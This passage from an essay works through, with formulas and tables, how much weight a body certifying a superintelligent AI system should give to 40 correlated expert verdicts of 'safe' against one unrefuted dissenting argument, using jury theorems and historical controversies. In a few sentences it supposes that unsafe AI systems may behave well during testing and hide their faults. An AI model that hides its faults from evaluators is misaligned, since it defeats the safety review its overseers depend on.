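Dellsén also offers a version without the second assumption. It requires the extra dependence to increase agreement in general by a larger factor than it increases agreement on truths. Given the matched individuals, though, this requirement just restates the conclusion, and Wright rejects it for much the same reason.

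Wright seems right that probability theory alone can't show that autonomy is valuable. But Dellsén's conclusion holds for ordinary copying among people who are usually right. When Chad stops working independently and copies Beth, the chance that both have the right answer rises by a factor of 1.2, from 25/36 to 30/36, while the chance that both have the same wrong answer rises by a factor of six, from 1/36 to 6/36.

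Wright's own defence of independence is that it helps groups find mistakes. If Iris accepts a claim only because Jill does, the group loses whatever objections Iris's training would have suggested. Wright calls the benefit of using more critical viewpoints "critical triangulation" and argues that it makes a group less likely to accept something false. On this account, deciding separately is of little use if the experts are all alike, because ten identical experts would in effect check the same evidence ten times. Wright would expect a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist who works with statistics to make fewer shared mistakes about a policy's long-term effects on unemployment than three macroeconomists from the same central bank. Discussion makes opinions less independent, but it can also help if Iris and Jill can together rule out possibilities that neither could rule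 out alone.

### The effective number of experts

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much information a group of correlated experts provides. In the simplest case, each of n experts estimates some quantity, such as the number of faults in a system. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. Every expert's error follows the same bell curve, centred on zero, and the errors of any two experts have the same correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, all the errors are identical.

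Statisticians measure the typical size of an error by its variance, the average of its square. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of all n estimates has an error with this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of k independent estimates has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, meaning the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the group:

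effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 experts | Worth of 40 experts | Worth of any number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | at most 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | at most 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | at most 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 40 experts are worth about 3.1 independent ones. Adding another 40 of the same kind would raise this only to 3.2, whereas halving the correlation among the original 40 would raise it to 5.8. If the errors are negatively correlated, as with people whose strengths complement each other, a group is worth more independent experts than it has members. For example, two experts whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones.

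If some pairs of experts are more correlated than others, the average correlation goes into the formula, as long as the body takes a simple average of the estimates. Suppose the 40 experts come from two schools of 20, with a correlation of 0.9 within each school and none between them. Together they are worth about 2.2 independent experts, slightly more than one per school.

The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no verdicts, but the effect is large enough for a rough guide to be useful. If each expert is right 60% of the time, 40 independent verdicts of "safe" would turn even odds into about 11 million to one. About 3.1 independent verdicts would give only 3.6 to one. If the dissenter is equally reliable and independent of the rest, the odds of safety fall to 2.4 to one, or about 70%. To return the odds to even, the dissenter's argument would need to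 be only 2.4 times as likely to exist if the system were unsafe as if it were safe. If all 40 verdicts were independent, it would need to be about 7 million times as likely.

The body would have to estimate the correlation. Experts on weather or inflation make hundreds of forecasts, so anyone can check whether they tend to be wrong together. The body could at most compare the errors the 40 made about weaker systems, and a new system may expose a shared weakness in their judgment that earlier systems never revealed.

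### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Experts sometimes reach the same verdict for reasons that can't both be true. Suppose 20 of the 40 experts say the system is safe because it can't make long-term plans, and the other 20 say it does make long-term plans but its training has made them harmless. At least 20 of them are wrong about the system's planning, even though all 40 say it is safe.

The disagreement is some evidence that the two groups did not copy each other, so their shared verdict should count for more. It also shows that many experts in the field can be wrong about this system. To see how these effects combine, suppose that each group counts as a single opinion with a 60% chance of being right about its reason, that the groups make mistakes independently, and that the system is unsafe if both reasons fail.

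| What the body hears | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| One group only | 60% |
| Two groups with compatible reasons | 84% |
| Two groups with incompatible reasons | 75% |

In the last row, the body knows that the groups can't both be right. Before it took this into account, there was a 48% chance that exactly one was right and a 16% chance that both were wrong, so the odds of safety are now 3 to 1. The second group's opinion still adds evidence, but less than it would if the two groups' reasons were compatible.

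This assumes that the body's opinion of the experts stays the same. If the contradiction lowered each group's chance of being right to 40%, the probability of safety would be only 57%, slightly less than after hearing one group. How much the contradiction matters depends on what the groups disagree about. A dispute over a fine point of theory might have little effect, but experts who can't agree on whether the system makes plans may not understand it well enough to certify it.

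Even at 75%, each reason has less than a 38% chance of being correct. That matters if the body wants to attach conditions to its approval. If the system is safe only because it can't plan, an upgrade that lets it plan would remove the protection, so the body should require a new review after any such upgrade. If the system already makes harmless plans, the body should worry more about changes to its training.

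Incompatible reasons are much weaker evidence of independence if the experts chose their verdict before their reasons. People who all want a release to go ahead can easily find different justifications for it. The body could ask each expert what they would conclude if their main reason were false. An expert who would switch to "unsafe" or "I don't know" is relying on that reason, but one who would immediately offer another reason for "safe" may not have been.

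### Do people notice repeated evidence?

People often fail to make these adjustments when they judge a consensus. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared a true consensus, in which several reports drew on separate original sources, with a false consensus, in which they all drew on the same one. In four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that a consensus based on separate sources was more believable.

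Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, found a less discouraging explanation, which is that participants may not have been sure the separate sources were independent. When the researchers emphasised that the data came from independent sources, people did become more confident in a true consensus than in a false one.

Members of a certifying body could make the same mistake as the participants, even if they know that repeated evidence shouldn't count twice. Before any member sees the total, their staff could reduce the risk by grouping the 40 verdicts according to the tests and data behind them and noting which tests were run by different people using different methods.

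## What the jury theorem proves when experts share their evidence

Grouping the verdicts by source will identify experts who relied on the same test, but it won't guarantee that the others are independent, because even people who have never met can be prone to the same mistakes.

### Common causes

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that wants to know, at the end of 2007, whether a recession is coming. The US housing market has begun to fall. The government consults a group of economic advisers who aren't allowed to communicate, and plans to adopt the majority's view. By Condorcet's theorem, a large enough group should almost certainly be right. But all the advisers read the same published accounts, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They also share theoretical assumptions, for example about how closely the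 prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay) move together. Either influence could lead nearly all of them to the same mistake, as could even the weather if it gave them all headaches.

Anything that influences two or more opinions is a common cause of them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that if two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they must have common causes, and the correlation disappears once all of those are held fixed. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the correlation between opinions disappears when only the truth is held fixed. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) points out that we can expect this if the truth is the opinions' only common cause. But shared data, textbooks and training are also common causes. Lewis's proposal would require asking each of the 41 experts for an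 opinion before they hear from one another, which prevents copying but removes none of these other causes.

Economists' record is consistent with the example. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that a consensus of economists had predicted none of the 49 recessions of 2009 a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *What Are Economists Getting Wrong Today?* He and two colleagues later studied 153 recessions in 63 countries and found that the consensus of private-sector economists had foreseen only five (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Shared data probably aren't the whole explanation, since forecasters also watch one another and may not want to stand alone.

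Language models give a cleaner test, because researchers can make them vote separately. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject items with known answers, such as computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation between the underlying judgements was about 0.6. Their formula for a simplified committee implies that if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority in even an infinitely large committee is wrong about 14% of the time, which is only modestly better than a single voter's 20%.

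### Votes that depend on the evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains how shared evidence affects the jury theorem. In Condorcet's model, each vote is a separate signal of the truth, as if every juror had seen the crime scene from a different angle. Real jurors usually all see the same evidence in court. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, that evidence can mislead all of them, and adding more jurors won't help.

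Dietrich and List therefore put a step between the truth and the votes:

truth → shared evidence → votes

Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent, and the truth has no further effect on them. The model defines competence by comparison with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with this observer. The evidence is misleading if even the ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

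Votes in this model are not independent in Condorcet's sense. If you knew for certain that a defendant was guilty and then learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. In Condorcet's model, the first ten votes would not change your prediction of the eleventh.

As the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, for the same reason as in Condorcet's theorem. The ideal observer is right only when the evidence isn't misleading. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is below 1 if the evidence can mislead. Adding jurors only reduces the chance that mistakes in reading the evidence sway the majority.

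When experts share evidence, even a small risk that the evidence misleads puts a limit on the majority's reliability, however carefully each person thinks. Ordinary copying is less harmful in this respect, because a group can tolerate a small amount of it. In a model by the statistician Philip Boland, described in Dietrich and Spiekermann's later survey of jury theorems, each voter has some chance of simply following an opinion leader. If that chance is below one in six and voters are otherwise right 60% of the time, more than half of them will tend to get the answer right even when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a huge group is still almost certain to be right.

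### The 9-to-1 limit

Suppose all 41 experts rely on the company's test report. Reports of this kind point to the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the system is safe or not, and each expert has a 60% chance of reading the report as an ideal observer would. Dietrich and List's formula for the odds, rewritten for this case, is:

odds of safety = odds before × (aR + 1 − a) / (bR + 1 − b)

Here a is the probability that the report points to "safe" if the system is safe, and b is the probability that it points to "safe" if the system is unsafe. R is how many times more probable the votes are if the report points to "safe" than if it points to "unsafe". If experts read the report correctly 60% of the time, R is 1.5 to the power of the margin. As R grows, the fraction approaches a/b, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

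The table starts from even odds. Its middle column gives Condorcet's case, in which each expert independently has a 60% chance of being right about the system itself.

| Margin for "safe" | Odds of safety if the experts are independent | Odds of safety if they share the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |
| 21 | about 5,000 to 1 | just under 9 to 1 |
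| 39 (40 votes to 1) | about 7 million to 1 | about 9 to 1 |
| Any larger margin | no limit | never above 9 to 1 |

A vote of 40 to 1 still makes it about 7 million times more likely that the report points to "safe" than to "unsafe". But that ratio applies to what the report indicates, not to whether the system is safe, so the body can be almost certain that the experts have read the report correctly and still face a 10% chance that the system is dangerous.

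Dietrich and List conclude that if a court may convict only when the probability of guilt is above 95%, and evidence of the available kind can't raise it that far, then even a unanimous jury of ten million couldn't justify a conviction. Likewise, a certifying body that required 95% confidence here couldn't reach it by consulting more readers of the report.

A second test could raise the odds substantially, while a million more readers of the first report would barely change them. If the second test also misled 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and another large panel agreed that it pointed to "safe", the odds would rise to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

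The two error rates can differ, and the one for unsafe systems usually matters more. Suppose the tests give reassuring results for 95% of safe systems but also for 30% of unsafe ones, perhaps because some unsafe systems behave well during testing. The limit is then 95 to 30, or about 3.2 to 1, and the probability of safety can't exceed 76%.

This makes the dissenter's task easier, at least for one kind of argument. If the odds are 9 to 1 that the system is safe, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of "unsafe" would bring the body back to even odds. If the dissenter argues that an unsafe system would have produced the same report, the 40 votes are hardly relevant, because they are evidence only of what the report supports. But 40 separate readings would still count against an argument that the 40 misread the report.

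Dietrich and List assume that the experts read the evidence independently. If the 40 all learned the same wrong theory of how training shapes an AI system, they may all misread the report in the same way. The theory is then another common cause, and even a large majority may not match the ideal observer.

### Why the theorem's two premises conflict

*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) gives an example of a flawed argument for the theorem's premises, involving judges who must acquit or convict. Someone might argue that the judges are competent because they get most cases right, and that their votes are independent because, once we fix a particular case, with its witnesses, its documents and the judges' discussion of it, nothing remains that could link the votes. The argument fails because it justifies competence over many cases but independence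 within a single case.

| What we hold fixed | Are the experts independent? | Are they competent? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | Usually not, because common causes vary from case to case | Probably, because misleading cases are a minority |
| The correct answer and every common cause | Yes, if they don't influence one another | Nobody can tell without knowing the answer |

The last cell is the most troublesome for the certifying body. An expert is competent on a particular question if the evidence and other circumstances make them more likely to answer it correctly than incorrectly. The body can see that the test report leads most experts to say "safe", so they are very competent if the system is safe and very incompetent if it isn't. To find out which, the body would have to know whether the system is safe.

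If the body instead treats its question as one drawn from a large class, competence is more plausible. Dietrich adds that systematic incompetence would be unstable, since people who noticed that they were usually wrong could do better by reversing all their judgements. This is a good argument about weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right, but it is weaker here because experts get less of that feedback. Competence also depends on which class the body chooses, since experts who are usually right about "AI systems" may not be usually right about "AI systems more capable than any before them".

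Dietrich thinks that someone deciding whether to trust a majority is normally uncertain about both the problem and the voters, so they can't assume independence. They need not be nearly certain that a large group is right.

### A revised theorem that still favours majorities

None of this shows that majorities are worse than individuals. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a revised theorem that keeps the more believable half of Condorcet's result. They assume that experts' judgments are independent only when all the common causes are held fixed, and they let competence vary from problem to problem. A problem is easy if each expert has a better than even chance of getting it right, and difficult if the chance is worse than even.

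A majority can be less reliable than a single expert even when each expert is right more often than not overall. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with each expert right 99% of the time, and half are slightly difficult, with each expert right 49% of the time. One expert is right 74% of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right about the easy problems and almost always wrong about the difficult ones, so it is right only about 50% of the time. In a group of 10,001, the majority is right 51% of the time.

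To rule this out, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that high competence is at least as common as equally extreme low competence. For example, problems on which experts are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 30% of the time. The assumption fails in the last example, which includes problems with a competence of 49% but none with a competence of 51%. When the assumption holds, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the proportion of problems that are easy, plus half the proportion on which experts are right exactly half the time. If the government's advisers find 80% of problems easy and 20% difficult, a very large panel of them will be right close to 80% of the time.

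One distribution of problems that they use as an illustration is:

| How often each expert is right | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 0% | 5% |

A single expert is right 57% of the time on this mixture. The majority in a group of 11 is right about 61% of the time, and in a group of 41 about 64%. No majority does better than 65%, the share of easy problems. The gain is modest, but a larger group always does better, even if the experts share data, theories and conditions that can impair judgment, such as headaches.

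The body also knows how the vote went, which changes the calculation. On this mixture, a split of 40 to 1 almost never happens unless each expert is right either 80% or 20% of the time. The first sort of problem is twice as common as the second, so the odds that the 40 are right are about 2 to 1. With such a lopsided vote, the odds depend on how often nearly everyone in the field is right together, compared with how often nearly everyone is wrong together.

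Odds of two to one are much weaker than 7 million to one, but they still favor the 40. Under the revised assumptions, the majority is never more likely to be wrong than right, whatever the split, if the body starts at even odds and difficult problems are no more common among unsafe systems than among safe ones. A body that has only the votes to go on should therefore follow the majority. But the condition about unsafe systems may well fail. A dangerous system that can hide its faults is harder to judge than a safe one, which makes a majority for "safe" weaker evidence than a majority for "unsafe".

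The revised theorem also changes what a body should do to improve its decision. In Condorcet's model, adding experts always helps, while discussion looks risky because it makes opinions less independent. In the revised model, discussion is a common cause of the experts' opinions, so it helps if it turns difficult problems into easy ones and hurts if it does the reverse. Adding experts soon stops helping much, because the group's accuracy is limited by how many of the problems they find easy. The body would probably gain more from better tests or a good discussion than from another 40 experts.

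### How much weight a better expert deserves

So far every expert has been equally competent. If some are better than others, a simple count wastes information. In the early 1980s several researchers worked out the best rule for independent voters, among them Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. When the two answers are equally likely at the start and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a voter who is right with probability p should get this weight:

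weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The group then chooses the answer with the greater total weight. The formula uses logarithms because independent verdicts multiply the odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side.

| How often the expert is right | Effect on the odds | Weight (natural logarithm) | Number of 60% experts with the same total weight |
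|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 80% | × 4 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 95% | × 19 | 2.94 | 7.3 |
| 99% | × 99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

One expert who is right 95% of the time therefore outweighs seven who are right 60% of the time, but not eight. The lone expert multiplies the odds by 19, while seven of the others together multiply them by about 17 and eight by about 26.

A weighted vote can be right more often than both a simple majority and the best expert. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of this group is right 87.7% of the time, and a vote with the best weights is right 92.7% of the time. Under those weights, the two strongest members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

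If the 40 were independent and each right 60% of the time, the dissenter could outweigh them only by being wrong less than about once in 11 million verdicts, which no human expert can manage. But for correlated voters, Shapley and Grofman recommend forming blocs, working out how reliable each bloc is as a whole, and weighting the blocs accordingly. If the 40 have all relied on a report that misleads 10% of the time, they form one bloc that is right at most 90% of the time, with a weight of 2.20. A dissenter with separate evidence who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94 and would outweigh them all, making the odds 19 to 9 that the system is unsafe. A dissenter who had read only the same report would belong to the bloc and have no such advantage.

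Some kinds of dependence between experts make it uncertain whether their agreement counts for or against their verdict. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three advisers is certain to be wrong on any given question, but nobody knows which one. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the group should follow a majority of two to one but reject a unanimous verdict. Real panels are unlikely to be like this, but Li and Hai show that a milder version can occur when voters' judgements are more closely correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Unanimous approval can then be a sign of a bad case that everyone has misjudged, and a lone dissenter could make the majority more believable.

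### Why nobody can measure the weights

Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating people's competence either by checking their record on earlier questions or by having the experts rate one another and combining the ratings. Neither method works well for the certifying body. It has no past verdicts on superintelligent systems to check, and ratings from the 40 would partly measure how much they disagree with the dissenter. If the 40 all learned from the same sources, their ratings would have the same faults as their verdicts.

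Records on weaker systems would not be precise enough to set the weights, even if they carried over perfectly. An expert who is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake, compared with about 82% for one who is right 99% of the time. A perfect score is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely from the better expert. Yet the formula gives the better expert over one and a half times the weight, and the difference equals the combined weight of about four experts who are right 60% of the time.

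Dietrich's point about single problems is a more basic obstacle. The body needs to know how likely each expert is to be right about this system, given the existing evidence. An expert with an excellent record may be relying on a test that worked for every earlier system but fails for this one.

The body can still try different guesses about how reliable each side is. If the bloc of 40 is right 90% of the time and the dissenter, working from separate evidence, is right 60% of the time, the probability that the system is safe is about 86%. If the bloc is right 80% of the time and the dissenter 95%, it is about 17%. The body should be suspicious of a precise figure from either side, because people can choose guesses that produce the answer they want.

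## What it shows that an argument has not been refuted

Most of the calculations so far have treated the dissenter as one more vote, perhaps with a higher weight. But the dissenter also has an argument that nobody has refuted, and it is tempting to take this as a sign that the argument is right. How good a sign it is depends on why there is no refutation. An argument can be:

- unexamined, if nobody competent has looked for a flaw;
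- tested, if capable critics have looked for a flaw and failed to find one;
- disputed, if critics have replied but the dissenter or others reject the reply.

The certifying body knows only that none of the 40 has written a reply. It therefore can't tell whether the argument has been tested or never examined, which greatly affects how much weight the argument deserves.

### How much survival is worth

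Call an argument sound if its premises are true and establish its conclusion. Let d be the probability that critics would find a flaw if the argument were unsound. An unsound argument then survives their scrutiny with probability 1 − d. A sound argument always survives, since it has no flaw to find. The rule for updating odds gives:

odds that the argument is sound = odds before × 1/(1 − d)

Suppose the body thinks an argument like the dissenter's has a 2% chance of being sound before anyone examines it, or odds of 1 to 49. If d is 0.5, survival doubles the odds to 2 to 49, or about 4%. If d is 0.95, survival multiplies the original odds by 20, to 20 to 49, or about 29%. The table also includes a higher starting probability of 10%.

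| Chance that critics would find a flaw (d) | Survival multiplies the odds by | Starting from 2% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody has looked) | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 29% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67% | 92% |

The formula assumes that critics never persuade everyone to reject a sound argument. If they did so for 20% of sound arguments and d were 0.95, an argument's survival would multiply the odds that it is sound by 16 instead of 20.

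Having many critics makes it easy to overestimate d. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to spot and half are hard, and each critic has a 90% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. Each critic then finds 47.5% of flaws on average. If ten critics each had an independent 47.5% chance of finding any given flaw, they would all miss it only about once in 600 times. But with this mix of flaws, they would all miss about 60% of the hard ones, and so about 30% of all flaws. Survival then multiplies the odds by only 3.3, which raises the 2% to about 6%. After the first few critics have failed, any remaining flaw is probably a hard one, so more critics of the same kind add little evidence.

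A flaw can be hard to find even in simple, widely used software. A search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java contained an error that programmers took nine years to discover, because it appears only with very large lists. Thousands of successful uses on short lists did not test for it.

### How hard critics look

Published criticism is rare, at least where researchers would expect to find it. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, looked at 330 leading journals in 22 fields. Only 207 accepted letters, commentaries or online comments criticising a published article, including just two of the 15 mathematics journals. Many journals limited the length or set a deadline. *The New England Journal of Medicine* allowed 175 words, within three weeks of publication. In a sample of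 2,066 articles from the journals that accepted criticism, only 39 (1.9%) had a linked critique.

The other 98% are unrefuted in the sense that no critique appears beside them, but it would be absurd to conclude that nearly all of them are sound. The absence of a retraction is also weak evidence that a paper is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg 2008) cites an estimate based on a large database of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. On that estimate, most of the papers that deserved retraction had not been retracted because too few people had checked them.

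Even critics who look carefully miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the reviewers received papers with nine major errors deliberately inserted and found 2.6 of them on average, or 29%. If an argument has a 2% chance of being sound and otherwise contains one flaw of this kind, then one such reviewer finding nothing raises that chance only to about 3%.

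AI systems can also act as critics. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) created 713 test cases by taking peer-reviewed papers and inserting errors that undermined a key claim. The best model tested, GPT 5, located the error 39.1% of the time when it could name ten suspicious passages. Models have improved greatly since then, so a body could now probably get a more thorough search at little cost. But an inserted error may be easier to find than a mistake in the assumptions that a whole field shares.

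The body could use the same method to estimate d for its own panel by sending the 40 experts the dissenter's argument along with several similar arguments that contain planted flaws. If the experts found 19 out of 20 planted flaws and nothing wrong with the dissenter's argument, that would be some evidence that the argument is sound. The body would also have to ask the experts to report what they found, because it can't distinguish a flaw that goes unreported from no flaw at all.

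### Unsound arguments with true conclusions

Even a complete refutation leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Ord and his colleagues give the general formula. If X is the event in question and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the dissenter's argument, if sound, proves the system unsafe, and the body would put the risk at 10% without the argument. If the argument has a 29% chance of being sound, the probability that the system is unsafe is 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.1, or about 36%. If someone then refutes the argument, the probability falls only to 10%.

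Ord and colleagues devised the formula for arguments that something is safe, and it applies to the majority's case too. It shows that a very small risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A), the risk if the report's reasoning is right. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe in that case, the real risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

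"Probing the Improbable" lists three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Checking the arithmetic catches such slips, but it won't reveal that the theory is wrong. The best remedy for that is a second argument for safety that doesn't rely on the first.

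Continental drift is a famous case of a true conclusion with a faulty argument. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. He pointed to the fit between the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic and to matching rocks and fossils on continents now separated by oceans. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the theory. One serious objection was that nobody knew of a force that could push continents through the ocean floor. Wegener suggested forces from the tides and the Earth's rotation, but geophysicists calculated that these were far too weak.

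The critics were right about the forces, but the continents do move. In the 1960s, measurements of magnetism in the sea floor showed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. The continents move with the sea floor on large plates. So the critics had refuted Wegener's mechanism but had not explained away his evidence from rocks and fossils. A certifying body that receives a reply to the dissenter should check which step of the argument the reply challenges, and how much of the case remains without that step.

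### Ulcers and bacteria

In the early 1980s, most doctors thought stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, with stress and diet as contributing factors. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, argued that the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, were responsible for most ulcers. Many specialists doubted this, partly because they believed bacteria couldn't live for long in stomach acid. They could also say the bacteria might merely settle in tissue that was already damaged.

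That second objection was reasonable, and experiments could test it. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and his stomach became inflamed. This showed that the bacteria can infect and inflame a healthy stomach, but not that they cause ulcers. Clinical trials then found that ulcers were much less likely to return if antibiotics had eliminated the bacteria. By 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health was recommending antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren received a Nobel Prize.

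New evidence changed doctors' minds, and even a layperson could follow it, since patients either relapsed or didn't. Critics had failed to disprove the idea in its first years, but that had shown very little. The body can't repeat this approach directly, because that would mean releasing a superintelligent system to see whether it causes harm, and the body is still deciding whether to release it.

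### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The nearest historical parallel to the certifying body's problem may be the argument that physicist Rainer Plaga published in 2008, shortly before the start of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the collider might produce microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had given two reasons not to worry:

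- such black holes should evaporate almost instantly, by giving off what physicists call Hawking radiation;
- even if they didn't, high-energy particles from space would have created similar ones in white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars, and the black holes would have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, described a possibility that he thought neither ruled out. He used a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate very weakly, but more strongly as they grow. In his example, a black hole inside the Earth grows to about one kilogram, when its radiation pushes away enough matter to stop further growth. It then gives off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb every second. A white dwarf containing such a black hole would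 look normal, so the survival of white dwarfs would not be evidence against this possibility.

Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a certain minimum mass, because existing theory can't describe smaller ones. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Plaga also argued that this limit was acceptable for ordinary research but not for an analysis of disaster risk.

Within weeks, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. They calculated that a black hole of the size Plaga described would normally emit about a tenth of a microwatt. His figure was 10²³ times larger. They said he had used a formula relating a black hole's mass to its radius that holds in ordinary space but is invalid where there are extra dimensions. His black hole was supposed to radiate less than the standard theory predicts, but by his figure it radiated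 far more. They also objected that their white-dwarf argument would still apply and that he had misquoted them.

Plaga corrected the quotation but rejected the main criticism. In an appendix to a later version, he answered that Giddings and Mangano had assumed the standard theory, which his scenario was meant to replace, and that he had used the disputed formula only to set the strength of the radiation at one reference mass. This defence leaves much of the criticism unanswered, because they had objected that the formula fails at such masses, and Plaga concedes in his own paper that it is unclear whether it holds there. He made a stronger point when he pointed out that their note had not addressed his argument about the minimum mass.

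Casadio, Harms and a colleague then used their own model to argue against catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that their conclusion depended on using a low value for a length in the theory. He calculated that growth could become dangerous if this length was above about 15 micrometres, and experiments at the time had ruled out only lengths above 44 micrometres.

The collider has since run for years without harm, and physicists have found no microscopic black holes in its collisions. This is reassuring but does not settle who was right in 2008, since Plaga had claimed only that some risk remained. A layperson reading the exchange could see that specialists had taken the argument seriously and identified a specific error, but would need to understand black holes in extra dimensions to judge whether Plaga's answer succeeded.

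An author's word is weak evidence that such an argument has not been refuted. Hardwicke's team found 58 critiques linked to their sampled articles. The original authors replied to 44 of these, and in 41 of the replies they asserted that their conclusions were unchanged. Suppose half of the 44 critiques did undermine the conclusions, and all three concessions came in response to those. Authors would then have refused to concede after 19 of 22 successful critiques and all 22 unsuccessful ones, so a refusal would multiply the odds that the argument had survived by less than 1.2.

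Outsiders may not find an agreed verdict in the literature either. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined critical comments based on replications and published in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2020. Researchers rarely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found substantial problems. In a survey, the original authors and their critics often disagreed about whether the paper's contribution still stood.

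### HIV and AIDS

The case of Peter Duesberg, the Berkeley virologist whom Grundmann mentions, shows what can happen when a government gives weight to a dissenter whose argument other scientists have answered. Duesberg thought HIV was harmless. He called it "a pussycat", according to Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026).

One of his main objections was that HIV did not meet Koch's postulates, the traditional tests of whether a microbe causes a disease. One of these tests, a legitimate one, is that the microbe must produce the disease in a new host. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* describes how animal experiments and the accidental infection of laboratory workers and dental patients seemed to meet it. Controlled trials also showed that drugs that act against the virus help people with AIDS. Researchers expected the denial to fade, but it had a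 minor revival in the early 2000s.

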